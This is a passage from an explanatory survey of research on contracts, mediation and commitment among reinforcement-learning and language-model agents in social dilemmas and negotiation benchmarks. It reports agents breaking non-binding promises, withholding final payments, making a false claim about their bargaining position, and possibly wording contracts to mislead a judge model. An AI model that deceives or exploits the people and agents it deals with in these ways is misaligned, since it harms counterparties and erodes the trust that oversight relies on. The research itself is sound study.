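### Contracts between reinforcement learners

Christoffersen and colleagues tested their contracts on groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In each game, the agents could choose only one number, the size of a payment. The researchers had already decided what the payment was for:

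| Game | The dilemma | The contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | A defector pays the others |
| Public Goods | Investments grow by 20%, but everyone shares the proceeds | Agents pay for whatever they do not invest |
| Harvest | Apples grow faster near other apples, but each agent gains by eating now | Agents pay for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby |
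| Cleanup | Apples need a clean river, but cleaning earns nothing | The others pay for each piece of waste an agent removes |
| Emergency Merge | Slow cars block an ambulance, which loses 100 points per time step while each car loses 1 | The ambulance pays cars that stay behind it, and cars ahead of it pay the ambulance |

The experiments compared contracts with three alternatives. In separate training, each agent pursued its own reward. With gifting, agents could give each other reward at any time but did not have to. In joint training, a single controller chose every agent's actions to maximise the total reward.

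In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached full cooperation at all three group sizes, while separate training and gifting led to mutual defection or close to it. Gifting fails because it doesn't change the game's equilibria. An agent that has already received the benefit of cooperation has no reason to give anything in return.

Contracts were harder to learn in the more complex games. A standard learning algorithm did much worse in Cleanup with four or eight agents than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is probably because agents respond badly to every contract early in training, so the proposer may give up on a good contract before the others have learned what to do under it.

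The researchers therefore developed a two-stage method called MOCA, short for Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning. For the first nine-tenths of training, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to act under each. The algorithm then fixes their play, and they learn only which contracts to propose and accept. To help the proposer explore, the algorithm counts the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. In a group of eight, this is a much weaker check than the theory's rule that every agent has a veto.

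With MOCA, the agents matched or beat joint training in almost every version of Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge. Joint training can fall short because its single controller has to search through every combination of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. It is therefore a useful comparison but not an upper limit on performance, even though a single controller could in principle do anything the separate agents do.

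There were two exceptions. In Public Goods, MOCA did worse than joint training, especially in larger groups, but the standard algorithm with contracts did not. In Harvest with two agents, separate training did best. The grid was so large that the agents hardly got in each other's way, so there was little dilemma to solve. Each result comes from five training runs.

Emergency Merge is a good test of payments because the cars lose time by letting the ambulance through. No agreement about actions alone would leave everyone better off, but the ambulance gains enough to compensate the cars.

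These agents learned to propose and accept the size of a reward transfer, which is a smaller achievement than learning to write a contract. In Harvest, for instance, the researchers had already identified eating isolated apples as the harmful behaviour. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the contracts by hand and that harmful behaviour may be harder to identify in more realistic settings.

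### The first experiments with language models

Two members of the same team soon tried contracts with language models. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) built social dilemmas in the video game Minecraft, where agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language. In a published sample negotiation, one agent agreed to give another 11 emeralds, partly to reward the other's extra work mining diamonds. Yocum and colleagues describe their evidence that contracts help as preliminary.

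Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, kept the fixed contracts of the reinforcement-learning work but let a language model choose the size of the payment. They presented the Prisoner's Dilemma as a story about two coconut sellers. If both set a low price, each earns $20. If only one sets a high price, that seller earns $30 and the other earns nothing. If both set a high price, each earns $10. These payoffs are those in the earlier table multiplied by ten. In the paper's transcript, GPT-4 proposed a $15 penalty for setting a high price, which is the 1.5-point contract multiplied by ten.

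The model's reasoning was less reliable than its proposal. It correctly calculated that a seller who broke the agreement would keep $15, less than the $20 from sticking to it. But it then decided to set a low price even if the other seller refused the contract, because it mistakenly thought a high price would probably earn nothing. Without a contract, a high price is always the better choice in that game.

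Yan and colleagues report that contracts raised the two players' combined reward from 20 to 60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That is impossible with the payoffs in the coconut story, where the two sellers can earn at most 40 between them and a contract only moves money from one to the other. Either the experiment used different payoffs or the figure is wrong. An increase is plausible, but the claimed 200% gain is unreliable.

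In a public goods game, GPT-4 agents all contributed the full amount in eight of ten runs. In one run, an agent refused the contract and contributed nothing, the others copied it, and they abandoned contracts. In a 20-round version of Harvest, contracts raised the total reward from 10.3 to 13.7, and the apples lasted for an average of 18 rounds instead of 13. GPT-4 agents sometimes accepted a penalty for picking nearby apples and then picked them anyway.

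The agents played worse when Yan and colleagues let them choose whom to contract with and for how long. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and each version of Harvest had only five runs, so this is weak evidence about newer models.

### Contracts against other mechanisms

The early studies compared contracts mainly with having no contract. A reader might wonder whether some simpler arrangement would have worked just as well. Tewolde and colleagues made that comparison in CoopEval, the benchmark whose payoffs appear in the earlier table, and used three other dilemmas besides the Prisoner's Dilemma:

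- In Public Goods, three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot. The pot grows by half and everyone shares it equally, so a player who contributes 1 point gets only half a point of it back.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
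- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. The second would get 20 by keeping everything, so the first has good reason not to invest.

Contracts were tested alongside three other mechanisms, meaning rules added to a game to support cooperation. With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of playing another round after each one, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. With reputation, players change partners every round. One version shows them only the new partner's past games, and a fuller version also shows the histories of that partner's earlier opponents.

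With mediation, a player can delegate its move to a mediator, whose plan depends on how many players delegate. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too, but 1 by defecting, because the mediator then defects for B. If B doesn't delegate, A gets the same from delegating as from defecting. The mediator makes each player's cooperation conditional on the other's, which no player could arrange alone. If the mediator cooperated even for a lone delegator, the other player could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting.

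Each model designed and proposed a contract or, under mediation, a mediator, and all the players voted on the proposals. The players then saw the winning proposal and decided whether to sign the contract or delegate to the mediator. A contract set a whole number of points that a player would lose or gain for each action, and it took effect only if everyone signed. The prompts gave the actions neutral labels instead of "cooperate" and "defect".

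The researchers used the same six entrants as in the games without added rules and ran every possible match-up three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They put all payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games below are the paper's average payoffs converted to that scale:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | All four |
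|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, own history | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Enforced contracts broadly do make agents cooperate, at least when enforcement is perfect. They raised the average outcome from close to universal defection to most of the way towards full cooperation.

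The ranking in the last column is less clear than it looks. Contracts and mediation nearly tied in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition beat both in the Trust Game. Contracts lead overall mainly because of Public Goods, the only game with three players. The paper's margins of error are 0.037 for the contract average and 0.082 for the mediation average, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

Models with a contract cooperated because the rules made it in their interest to do so, not because they had become more public-spirited. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their decisions, and the most common were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy.

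### If theory guarantees cooperation, why run the experiment?

Someone could object that the models' cooperation was never in doubt, because the experimenters chose mechanisms that make cooperation rational and told the models to maximise their points.

Tewolde and colleagues' own Theorem 1 seems to support this objection. It applies to any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the theorem, players with contracts or mediation can get the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and the fuller version of reputation if further rounds are likely enough.

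The proof uses the same idea each time. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome as long as everyone else does, and if anyone deviates, they all go back to the original equilibrium. When the game is repeated, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 point in that round and then loses 1 point in every later round that the other player punishes it. The next three rounds have an 80%, 64% and 51% chance of taking place, so the expected loss over those rounds alone is about 1.95 points, which is more than the 1 point gained by defecting.

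With contracts, the players agree on a transfer large enough to make cooperation the dominant strategy. They defect if the vote produces any other contract or if someone refuses to sign.

The theorem doesn't explain why these mechanisms' scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.801. With only three rounds of history, the paper proves a weaker result for repetition and reputation, about ordinary Nash equilibria, but scores also differed between mechanisms with the same guarantee. Repetition scored far higher than reputation. Contracts and mediation share the stronger guarantee, but in Public Goods they scored 0.88 and 0.47.

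Some of the behaviour contradicted the theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler reputation system, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points when the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, although a longer expected future should make a good reputation more valuable. Models were also less cooperative towards partners who had cooperated in the previous round than towards partners with no history. Giving models more information about other players' pasts made results slightly worse.

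The theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't determine which one agents will reach. The mechanisms differ in how much they require of agents. Repetition requires an agent to anticipate how its partner will react over several rounds. Reputation requires it to interpret a stranger's record and expect other strangers to interpret its own. Once everyone has signed a good contract, an agent only has to notice that cooperating gives it a higher payoff. The objection therefore has some merit for this last step, where the models needed the simplest reasoning, but much less for the earlier steps, where they had to design a workable contract and agree to it.

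### Writing and signing good terms

Most of the contracts the models proposed would have supported cooperation. In Public Goods, 94% made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81% did. Qwen3-30B accounted for the shortfall in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its contracts made cooperation an equilibrium but not a dominant choice. The Trust Game was harder, with 83% of Claude's contracts supporting cooperation, compared with between 50% and 67% for the other models.

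The models' mediators made joint delegation an equilibrium in 80% to 89% of cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game. The rate was roughly 22 percentage points lower in the other two games.

One good proposal was often enough, because voting eliminated the bad ones. In most of the games, all the players approved at least one proposal 70% to 90% of the time. They then all signed the winning contract at even higher rates. Mediation often failed at this stage because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not reliably delegate to the mediator. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as its best option but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

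Contracts could also confuse the weaker models. As a check, Tewolde and colleagues included the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and players only have to coordinate. Qwen3-30B averaged 3.53 points there with contracts, 3.56 with no mechanism and 4.94 with repetition.

Enforcement can also hurt an agent that signs bad terms or misjudges how the others will act. In Public Goods with contracts, Claude averaged only 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Gemini and Qwen3-30B averaged more than the 1.5 points that each player gets from full cooperation, so some of their gains came out of other players' payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Claude's average has a margin of error of 0.62, so its scores must have varied greatly between runs.

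### What happens when successful models spread

The averages so far assume that every model is equally common. Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics to estimate what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. They started with equal shares of each model and ran 1,000 steps.

Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021, because models that didn't cooperate displaced those that did. With a mechanism, it rose to 0.992 for repetition, 1.000 for mediation and 0.999 for contracts. The models whose share shrank were now mainly those that used the mechanism poorly, such as GPT-4o. Under contracts in Public Goods, Qwen3-30B ranked second at first but second to last once the population had changed. There is no result for reputation, because its constantly changing partners don't fit the method.

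Repetition did almost as well as contracts once the weaker models had mostly disappeared, even though it does not require enforcing promises. This suggests that much of the advantage of contracts comes from helping agents of mixed ability cooperate. Contracts may be unnecessary when all the agents are capable and meet repeatedly.

The simulation is limited, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's was, because models only become more or less common and never learn or change their strategies. A developer who wanted to profit from contracts could train a model to propose terms that only look fair, or to find agents that sign too readily. Tewolde and colleagues leave such purpose-built agents to future work.

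## What happens when agents write their own contracts?

In most of the contract experiments so far, the researchers chose the form of the deal and the agents filled in a number or two. A rule like "anyone who defects pays 1.5 points" leaves nothing to interpret. When agents negotiate in ordinary language, they may leave out an important case or read the same words differently. Experiments with such contracts therefore need a judge to decide what the agents agreed to, usually another language model.

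### A board game with promises

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* uses a benchmark called CT-Bench to test what happens when agents write their own contracts. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a 4 by 4 board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. To step onto a square, a player gives up one chip of that square's colour. The start and goal squares are green, and the other 14 are half red and half blue. Red begins with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue begins with 14 blue and 2 green.

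A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player that uses its own chips for all six ends with 10 chips and 70 points.

In the main version, players cannot swap chips. They can only promise to pay for each other's later moves. For example, Red might promise to pay for two of Blue's moves onto red squares if Blue pays for two of Red's moves onto blue squares. These promises are not binding. When Blue wants to step onto a red square, Red decides whether to pay, and Red keeps 5 points by refusing.

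The benchmark has 80 boards of three types:

- On 20 independent boards, each player can reach the goal alone.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B, each playing against a copy of itself. The prompt told the agents to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit. It also gave each agent both players' best routes, so the agents had to bargain well but didn't have to find paths. Each model played each board once under each set of rules, except GPT-4.1, which played five times.

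Without contracts, players failed to keep 32% of their promises on average. The rate was 1% for Haiku, 23% for GPT-4.1, 53% for Llama Scout and 94% for Qwen-3-30B. On the asymmetric boards, no game left both players better off than they could have been alone.

### Three forms of contract

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract for up to eight turns before anyone moved. They compared three forms.

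In a structured tile contract, the players agree, square by square, who will supply the chips for whose move. A judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns the conversation into a structured record, which both players must approve. The environment then transfers the chips automatically. If a player has run out of a chip it owes, it scores 0 for the whole game.

A natural-language tile contract starts with the same kind of negotiation, but nobody compiles a record of the agreement. The judge rereads the entire conversation at each turn to decide whether it covers the proposed move.

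With a points contract, each player agrees to give the other between 0 and 20 points if the giver reaches the goal. The judge again compiles a record for both to approve, and the environment transfers the points at the end. This contract doesn't oblige anyone to give up a chip for the other's move, but it can make doing so worthwhile. Suppose Red can finish alone with 70 points and Blue needs one red chip. If Red gives up the chip, Red drops to 65 and Blue can reach 75. If Blue has agreed to give Red 10 points on finishing, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65, so both gain.

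### One contract from dialogue to enforcement

In a published example, two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated a structured tile contract on a board where each player depended on the other. The start square is (0,0) and the goal is (3,3).

Red's opening offer included a red chip for square (1,0), which is blue. Blue pointed out the mistake and claimed that it could finish without any help. This was false, because on these boards neither player can finish alone, but Red accepted the claim and added a green chip to its offer. The new offer also had an error. Red offered a red chip for the goal, which is green, and left out the red square (3,1) on Blue's route. Blue corrected this too, threatened to walk away if Red refused, and Red agreed to these terms:

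| Square | Who steps on it | Who pays | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | Red | Blue | Blue |
| (2,1) | Red | Blue | Blue |
| (3,2) | Red | Blue | Blue |
| (2,0) | Blue | Red | Red |
| (3,1) | Blue | Red | Red |
| (3,3) | Blue | Red | Green |

Under the benchmark's rules, the judge now writes these six entries into the record and both players confirm it. When Red steps onto (0,1), the environment takes a blue chip from Blue, and Blue cannot refuse. If both follow the routes they discussed, each spends three chips on its own moves and three on the other's, so each finishes with 10 chips and 70 points. That is the highest joint score the board allows.

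If Blue had accepted the second offer, the environment would have enforced that too, and Blue would have had to rely on a non-binding promise to get onto (3,1). The deal they reached was good because one agent checked it carefully, even though that agent was wrong about its own bargaining position.

### Which contracts helped

The table gives averages over all six models and all boards. Joint reward is a share of the maximum. Inequality is 0 if both players score the same and 0.5 if one player gets everything.

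| Contract | Joint reward | Inequality | Both players finished | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.18 | 60% | 32% |
| Natural-language tile | 0.75 | 0.21 | 57% | 33% |
| Points | 0.78 | 0.17 | 62% | 30% |
| Structured tile | 0.89 | 0.12 | 79% | 29% |

Only the structured tile contract clearly helped. It most helped the models that had done badly without it, raising Qwen-3-30B's joint reward from 0.52 to 0.82 and GPT-4.1's from 0.72 to 0.88. Haiku and Llama Maverick already scored above 0.9 and hardly changed.

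Agents made 38% fewer promises with the contract because it had already settled many of the moves. They broke almost as large a share of those promises as they did without it, so the contract didn't make them more trustworthy. In a second version of the game, players swap chips on the spot, so nobody has to trust a promise. The structured contract raised joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84 in that version, which suggests that it helped in the first version mainly by solving the commitment problem.

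A structured contract also protected a capable model from an unreliable partner when GPT-4.1 was paired with Qwen-3-30B on mutually dependent boards. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points and Qwen averaged 51.5. With a structured contract, their averages rose to 48.5 and 65.2.

### When only one player needs help

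Inequality was highest on the asymmetric boards, where the structured contract raised Blue's average reward by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. Red was in the stronger position but rarely benefited from it. Blue has no red chips, so it can help Red in return mainly by covering blue squares, which Red can use only by leaving the route it would have taken alone. The models seldom seem to have planned that far ahead. In 49% of these contracts, each player covered the same number of squares. Only 6% of asymmetric boards left both players with more than they could have got alone.

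Points are easier to bargain over, and the stronger player took advantage of this. In 39% of points contracts on asymmetric boards, only one player was due to receive anything. In one of these contracts, Red opened by demanding 20 points for its help and settled for 18, while promising nothing in return. When GPT-4.1's players could see each other's position and chips, Red secured a net 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when they could not.

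Yet points contracts barely raised the joint reward. GPT-4.1 accepted every one, but its joint reward rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. After signing, the players still had to arrange help through non-binding promises and keep them, so a contract could give an agent a good reason to cooperate without the agent acting on it.

### How much depends on the judge

The natural-language contract did worst on mutually dependent boards, where both players finished in 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a structured one. The judge's errors probably don't explain this result. It had to interpret a rambling conversation at every turn, but the researchers found only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, and in each, it confused one square with a neighbouring one.

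The players themselves were the larger problem. Under both kinds of tile contract, they covered only about 2.6 of the four squares the two of them needed per game, so they had to arrange the rest afterwards. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game with a structured contract, but only 1.4 with a natural-language one. When they declined a deal, they cited the contract as a reason not to need it 94% of the time in the natural-language games and 74% of the time in the structured games. They seem to have treated a partial agreement as a complete one. A structured contract probably makes the gaps easier to see because it lists the covered squares.

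The judge may be less reliable than its low error rate suggests. The rate covers only moves the judge approved, so it excludes any that the judge wrongly refused. The deals were also simple lists of squares, and the judge was one of the six models tested. A contract about the quality of some work would be harder to judge, and an agent might word it to mislead the judge. The structured form limits this risk because both players see the judge's interpretation before it binds them.

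### Supplier contracts that nobody enforces

CT-Bench has no chance events once play begins, so a careful agent could foresee everything that matters. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that chance events can disrupt. In its main setting, a customer and a caterer negotiate in English over weekly deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, with up to 50 rounds of proposals. They then carry out the deal over 11 weeks, alternating between payment and production. Ingredient prices may change, stock may spoil and part of an order may not arrive. Only the caterer sees these problems. The two cannot renegotiate, but nothing forces either side to keep the agreement.

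To score a contract written in free text, the ContractSim benchmark first uses a language model to translate it into a test that any complete history of the 11 weeks either passes or fails. It then treats the contract as the set of all joint policies that produce a passing history with a probability of at least 95%. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it may face, and a joint policy is a pair of policies, one for each side.

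For example, suppose a delivery requires four tomatoes and the caterer has none in stock. In the most random environments, an order for four is equally likely to bring two, three or four. A caterer that orders exactly four will therefore break the contract two times out of three, even if it means well. An order for eight always brings at least four, but the caterer pays for all eight. If the agreed price doesn't cover this, the caterer can comply only at a loss.

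This way of reading contracts also shows how they can be incomplete. The terms may allow several policies, or they may become impossible to meet in a situation nobody planned for.

### Rational baselines

A standard equilibrium analysis would be of little use as a benchmark here, because games like this have many equilibria, including some with no trade at all. Sajja and colleagues instead built three idealised players for the delivery stage:

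- The Rational Complier earns as much as it can while keeping to the contract.
- The Rational Exploiter does whatever pays best against a complier. Here it never pays or never delivers.
- The Rational Conditional Complier keeps to the contract until the other side breaks it, then stops dealing.

They built two more for the negotiation. The honest and optimal negotiators reveal all their private information and search every possible contract to find the frontier, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. The concessionary negotiators reveal nothing. Each starts with an ambitious target and lowers it towards what it would get by walking away. If a supplier first aims to gain 40 from the deal and concedes at a steady rate, it will accept a gain of 20 halfway to the deadline.

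### Contract quality falls as luck matters more

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all released in 2026, negotiated in all nine pairings across six environments. They agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations. Without randomness, some of their contracts lay on the ideal frontier. With high randomness and a customer who valued the food little, only three of the nine pairings wrote contracts that benefited both sides on average. When the customer valued the food more, seven did. In the other four environments, all nine did.

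Across all environments, 77.4% of contracts met the 95% reliability standard, and 15.1% left at least one side worse off than walking away. The models added clauses about what to do if something went wrong, such as carrying a shortfall over to the next week, only when a prompt encouraged them to. These clauses barely improved the contracts' reliability.

Randomness may not be the only problem, because the random environments also have higher costs, which left less to gain from trading. A tomato costs $2 in the environments without randomness. In the most random ones, it costs $2.50 on average and about a quarter of each order goes missing, so each tomato that arrives costs about $3.33. The low-value customer values a bowl of soup, which takes one tomato, at only $3 but requires at least one bowl every week.

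Still, the concessionary negotiators, without sharing private information, found contracts in the same environment that were reliable and good for both sides. The comparison somewhat favors these negotiators, because Sajja and colleagues plotted the negotiators' best results over many settings against averages of three ordinary negotiations for each pair of models. But it shows that good contracts were available and the models often missed them.

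### Breaking contracts that are easy to keep

Sajja and colleagues tested delivery separately, using 180 contracts they had generated themselves. When playing the customer against a conditional complier, Claude broke the contract first in 27% of games, Gemini in 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once it had all the food. When playing the supplier, Claude broke the contract first in 42% of games, Gemini in 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 29%.

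Models broke the contracts about as often when an ideal supplier could meet the terms 95% of the time as when it could do so only 55% of the time, so the difficulty of the terms doesn't explain the breaches. In one case, a Claude supplier delivered reliably until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped.

The instructions told agents only to maximise their own utility, and withholding a final payment does that when there is no penalty. Telling them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breach rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%. It also reduced their earnings, and as suppliers they made substantially less than the ideal conditional complier. CT-Bench's environment made this kind of opportunism impossible for any move the contract covered, while ContractSim suggests how agents behave without that protection.

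### What a contract cannot see

Better drafting would fix many of these contracts, but it can't help where the enforcer can't check what happened. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) studied this limit in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, using the economic theory of incomplete contracts. They consider any rule a designer might impose, including payments, fines and restrictions. The rule can't distinguish every possible state of the world, so it has to treat some different states alike.

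The theorem assumes that agents are selfish and play a Nash equilibrium. It also assumes that, whatever rule the designer picks, there is some chance of reaching a state where no outcome with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium. In those states, even the best equilibrium gives a lower total payoff. In all other states, agents can at most match the highest total, so the average loss is above zero under every rule.

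Suppose a contract in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma fines defectors 1.5 points, but defection leaves no trace in 10% of games, and the players know which games these are. In those games, the contract has to treat defectors and cooperators the same, so each player gains 1 point by defecting. Both defect and get 2 points in total instead of 4. The average loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points per game, and a larger fine would not reduce it.

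It matters that the players know which games are untraceable. If they didn't, a defector would expect to lose 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 points under the contract to gain 1, so the same contract would deter defection. The theorem treats equilibria in each state separately, which suits agents who know more than the enforcer.

The theorem's main assumption already contains most of its conclusion, so its force depends on how often that assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds in two kinds of social dilemma. In one, the enforcer cannot distinguish some defections from cooperation using any evidence it can use. In the other, the gain from defecting exceeds the largest penalty the rule can impose. They accept that the assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

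The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected earlier that parties who can foresee their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate can write a contract about payoffs without describing the events behind them. Other economists have replied that this assumes too much about what real negotiators can do. The models in ContractSim had trouble pricing a pizza delivery under uncertainty, which makes that reply more plausible for current agents.

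### Prosocial agents

Huang and colleagues propose changing the agents' objectives. A prosocial agent maximises its own payoff plus λ (lambda) times the total payoff of all players, where λ is the weight it gives to the group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator values cooperating at 2 + 4λ and defecting at 3 + 3λ, so it cooperates if λ is above 1. The same threshold applies against a defector, so two agents with λ above 1 cooperate even when defection can't be detected. They need to know which action is best for the group, but they don't have to prove that they took it.

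To test this, the researchers added hidden effort to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players chose whether to cooperate and also whether to make a high or low effort, but contracts could depend only on the first choice. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, played with instructions to maximise their own payoff, with instructions to maximise the group's, or with neither. Some agents had no contract, some negotiated one that nobody enforced, and some negotiated one that a coding agent turned into a program and enforced. The table shows how often they reached the best total payoff:

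| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Prosocial | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The first row fits the theorem. Under enforced contracts, selfish agents mostly cooperated, as required, but skimped on effort, which was hidden and so couldn't be enforced. Removing hidden effort shrank the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under an enforced contract from 60 percentage points to 16, which was no longer statistically significant.

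The last row mainly shows that the models can follow an instruction and find the best option, because the researchers told both players to maximise the same total. The middle row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Agents told neither to be selfish nor to maximise the total did very well after negotiating a contract that nobody enforced. Discussing a contract seems to have changed how they played, even though it did not change their payoffs. The large shortfall under enforced contracts therefore applies to agents told to be selfish, which a developer might not deploy.

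Huang and colleagues also had agents share a fishing pond over several months. When the fish stock grew at a known, fixed rate, a contract could have specified the ideal catch. But enforced contracts reduced the total catch compared with no contract, because the agents set limits far below what the pond could sustain. They revised an inefficient contract in only 12.2% of the rounds where one was in force. Unenforced contracts increased the catch, and switching from selfish to prosocial agents increased it more.

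Prosocial agents are easy to exploit, and a single selfish agent can make the pond collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might check whether each other's code is prosocial before working together, which would bring back the difficulties of reading an opponent's program. They did not measure whether the coding agent's programs matched what the agents had agreed to.

### Does the theorem undercut perfectly enforced contracts?

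The theorem is consistent with the earlier results on enforced contracts. The guarantee by Christoffersen and colleagues requires an environment that can detect every action and impose penalties as large as anything an agent could earn. In CoopEval, a contract could attach a payment to any action. Neither of Huang and colleagues' two conditions applies under those rules. The high cooperation in these experiments is therefore evidence about agents whose actions are all visible to the enforcer, and doesn't justify expecting the same where effort is hidden or penalties are capped.

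The theorem guarantees only a minimum loss of cooperation in such cases, equal to the probability of the least likely state times the smallest possible shortfall in total payoff. In the example with untraceable defection, this minimum is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points, half the actual loss. If the least likely state were rarer, the minimum could be negligible.

The theorem would apply even to agents that drafted perfectly, but much of the loss in the experiments came from ordinary mistakes. CT-Bench's players left squares they needed out of their contracts, even though they could see all of them. ContractSim's models missed deals that a simple bargaining rule found, and the agents at the pond wrote a poor limit when they could have written the ideal one.

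## What happens when an agent can bind itself?

A contract needs the consent of everyone it binds, but an agent that can restrict its own options can do so alone. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) describes this ability as a game with two stages. In the first stage, each player may give up some of its actions, and in the second, the players play the game that remains.

One player's unconditional commitment can't produce mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other player still gains by defecting. Binding both players to cooperate doesn't solve the problem either. Each would get 2, but either could get 3 by staying unbound and defecting.

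Commitment can achieve more over several rounds than in one. Renou showed that it can lead to efficient outcomes in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, where, by the standard argument, both players defect in every round. This is probably because a plan for several rounds can respond to what the other player has already done.

### Commitments that respond to commitments

If two players in a single-round game each promise to do whatever the other does, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to match the other's move and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome keeps both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

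They avoid the problem by having each commitment respond to the other player's commitment, not to the action that follows from it. In their example, a divorcing couple can hire lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Either spouse can also go without a lawyer, in which case the other side's lawyer can't tell in advance what that spouse will do. If being aggressive counts as defecting, A's payoffs are:

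| | B hires a flexible lawyer | B hires a tough lawyer | B cooperates, no lawyer | B defects, no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A hires a flexible lawyer** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **A hires a tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates, no lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects, no lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A flexible lawyer is never worse for A than the alternatives. If both spouses hire one, each gets 2, and a spouse who switches alone gets 1 or 0. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even without repeating the game. Hiring two tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, because neither spouse can get more than 1 by switching alone.

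Kalai and colleagues prove a much more general result for two-player games. With a rich enough set of these devices, the players can reach any feasible pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each gets at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1, so the possible results include 2 each, but also 2.5 for A and 1 for B. Conditional commitments make cooperation possible but leave the players to bargain over its terms. Kalai and colleagues also caution that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life.

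### When both drivers lock the wheel

The dangers are easier to see in Chicken. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | B yields | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If only one driver locks its wheel, it gets 3 and the other gets 1, but if both do, each gets 0. Deciding whether to bind oneself is therefore another game of Chicken, played one step earlier.

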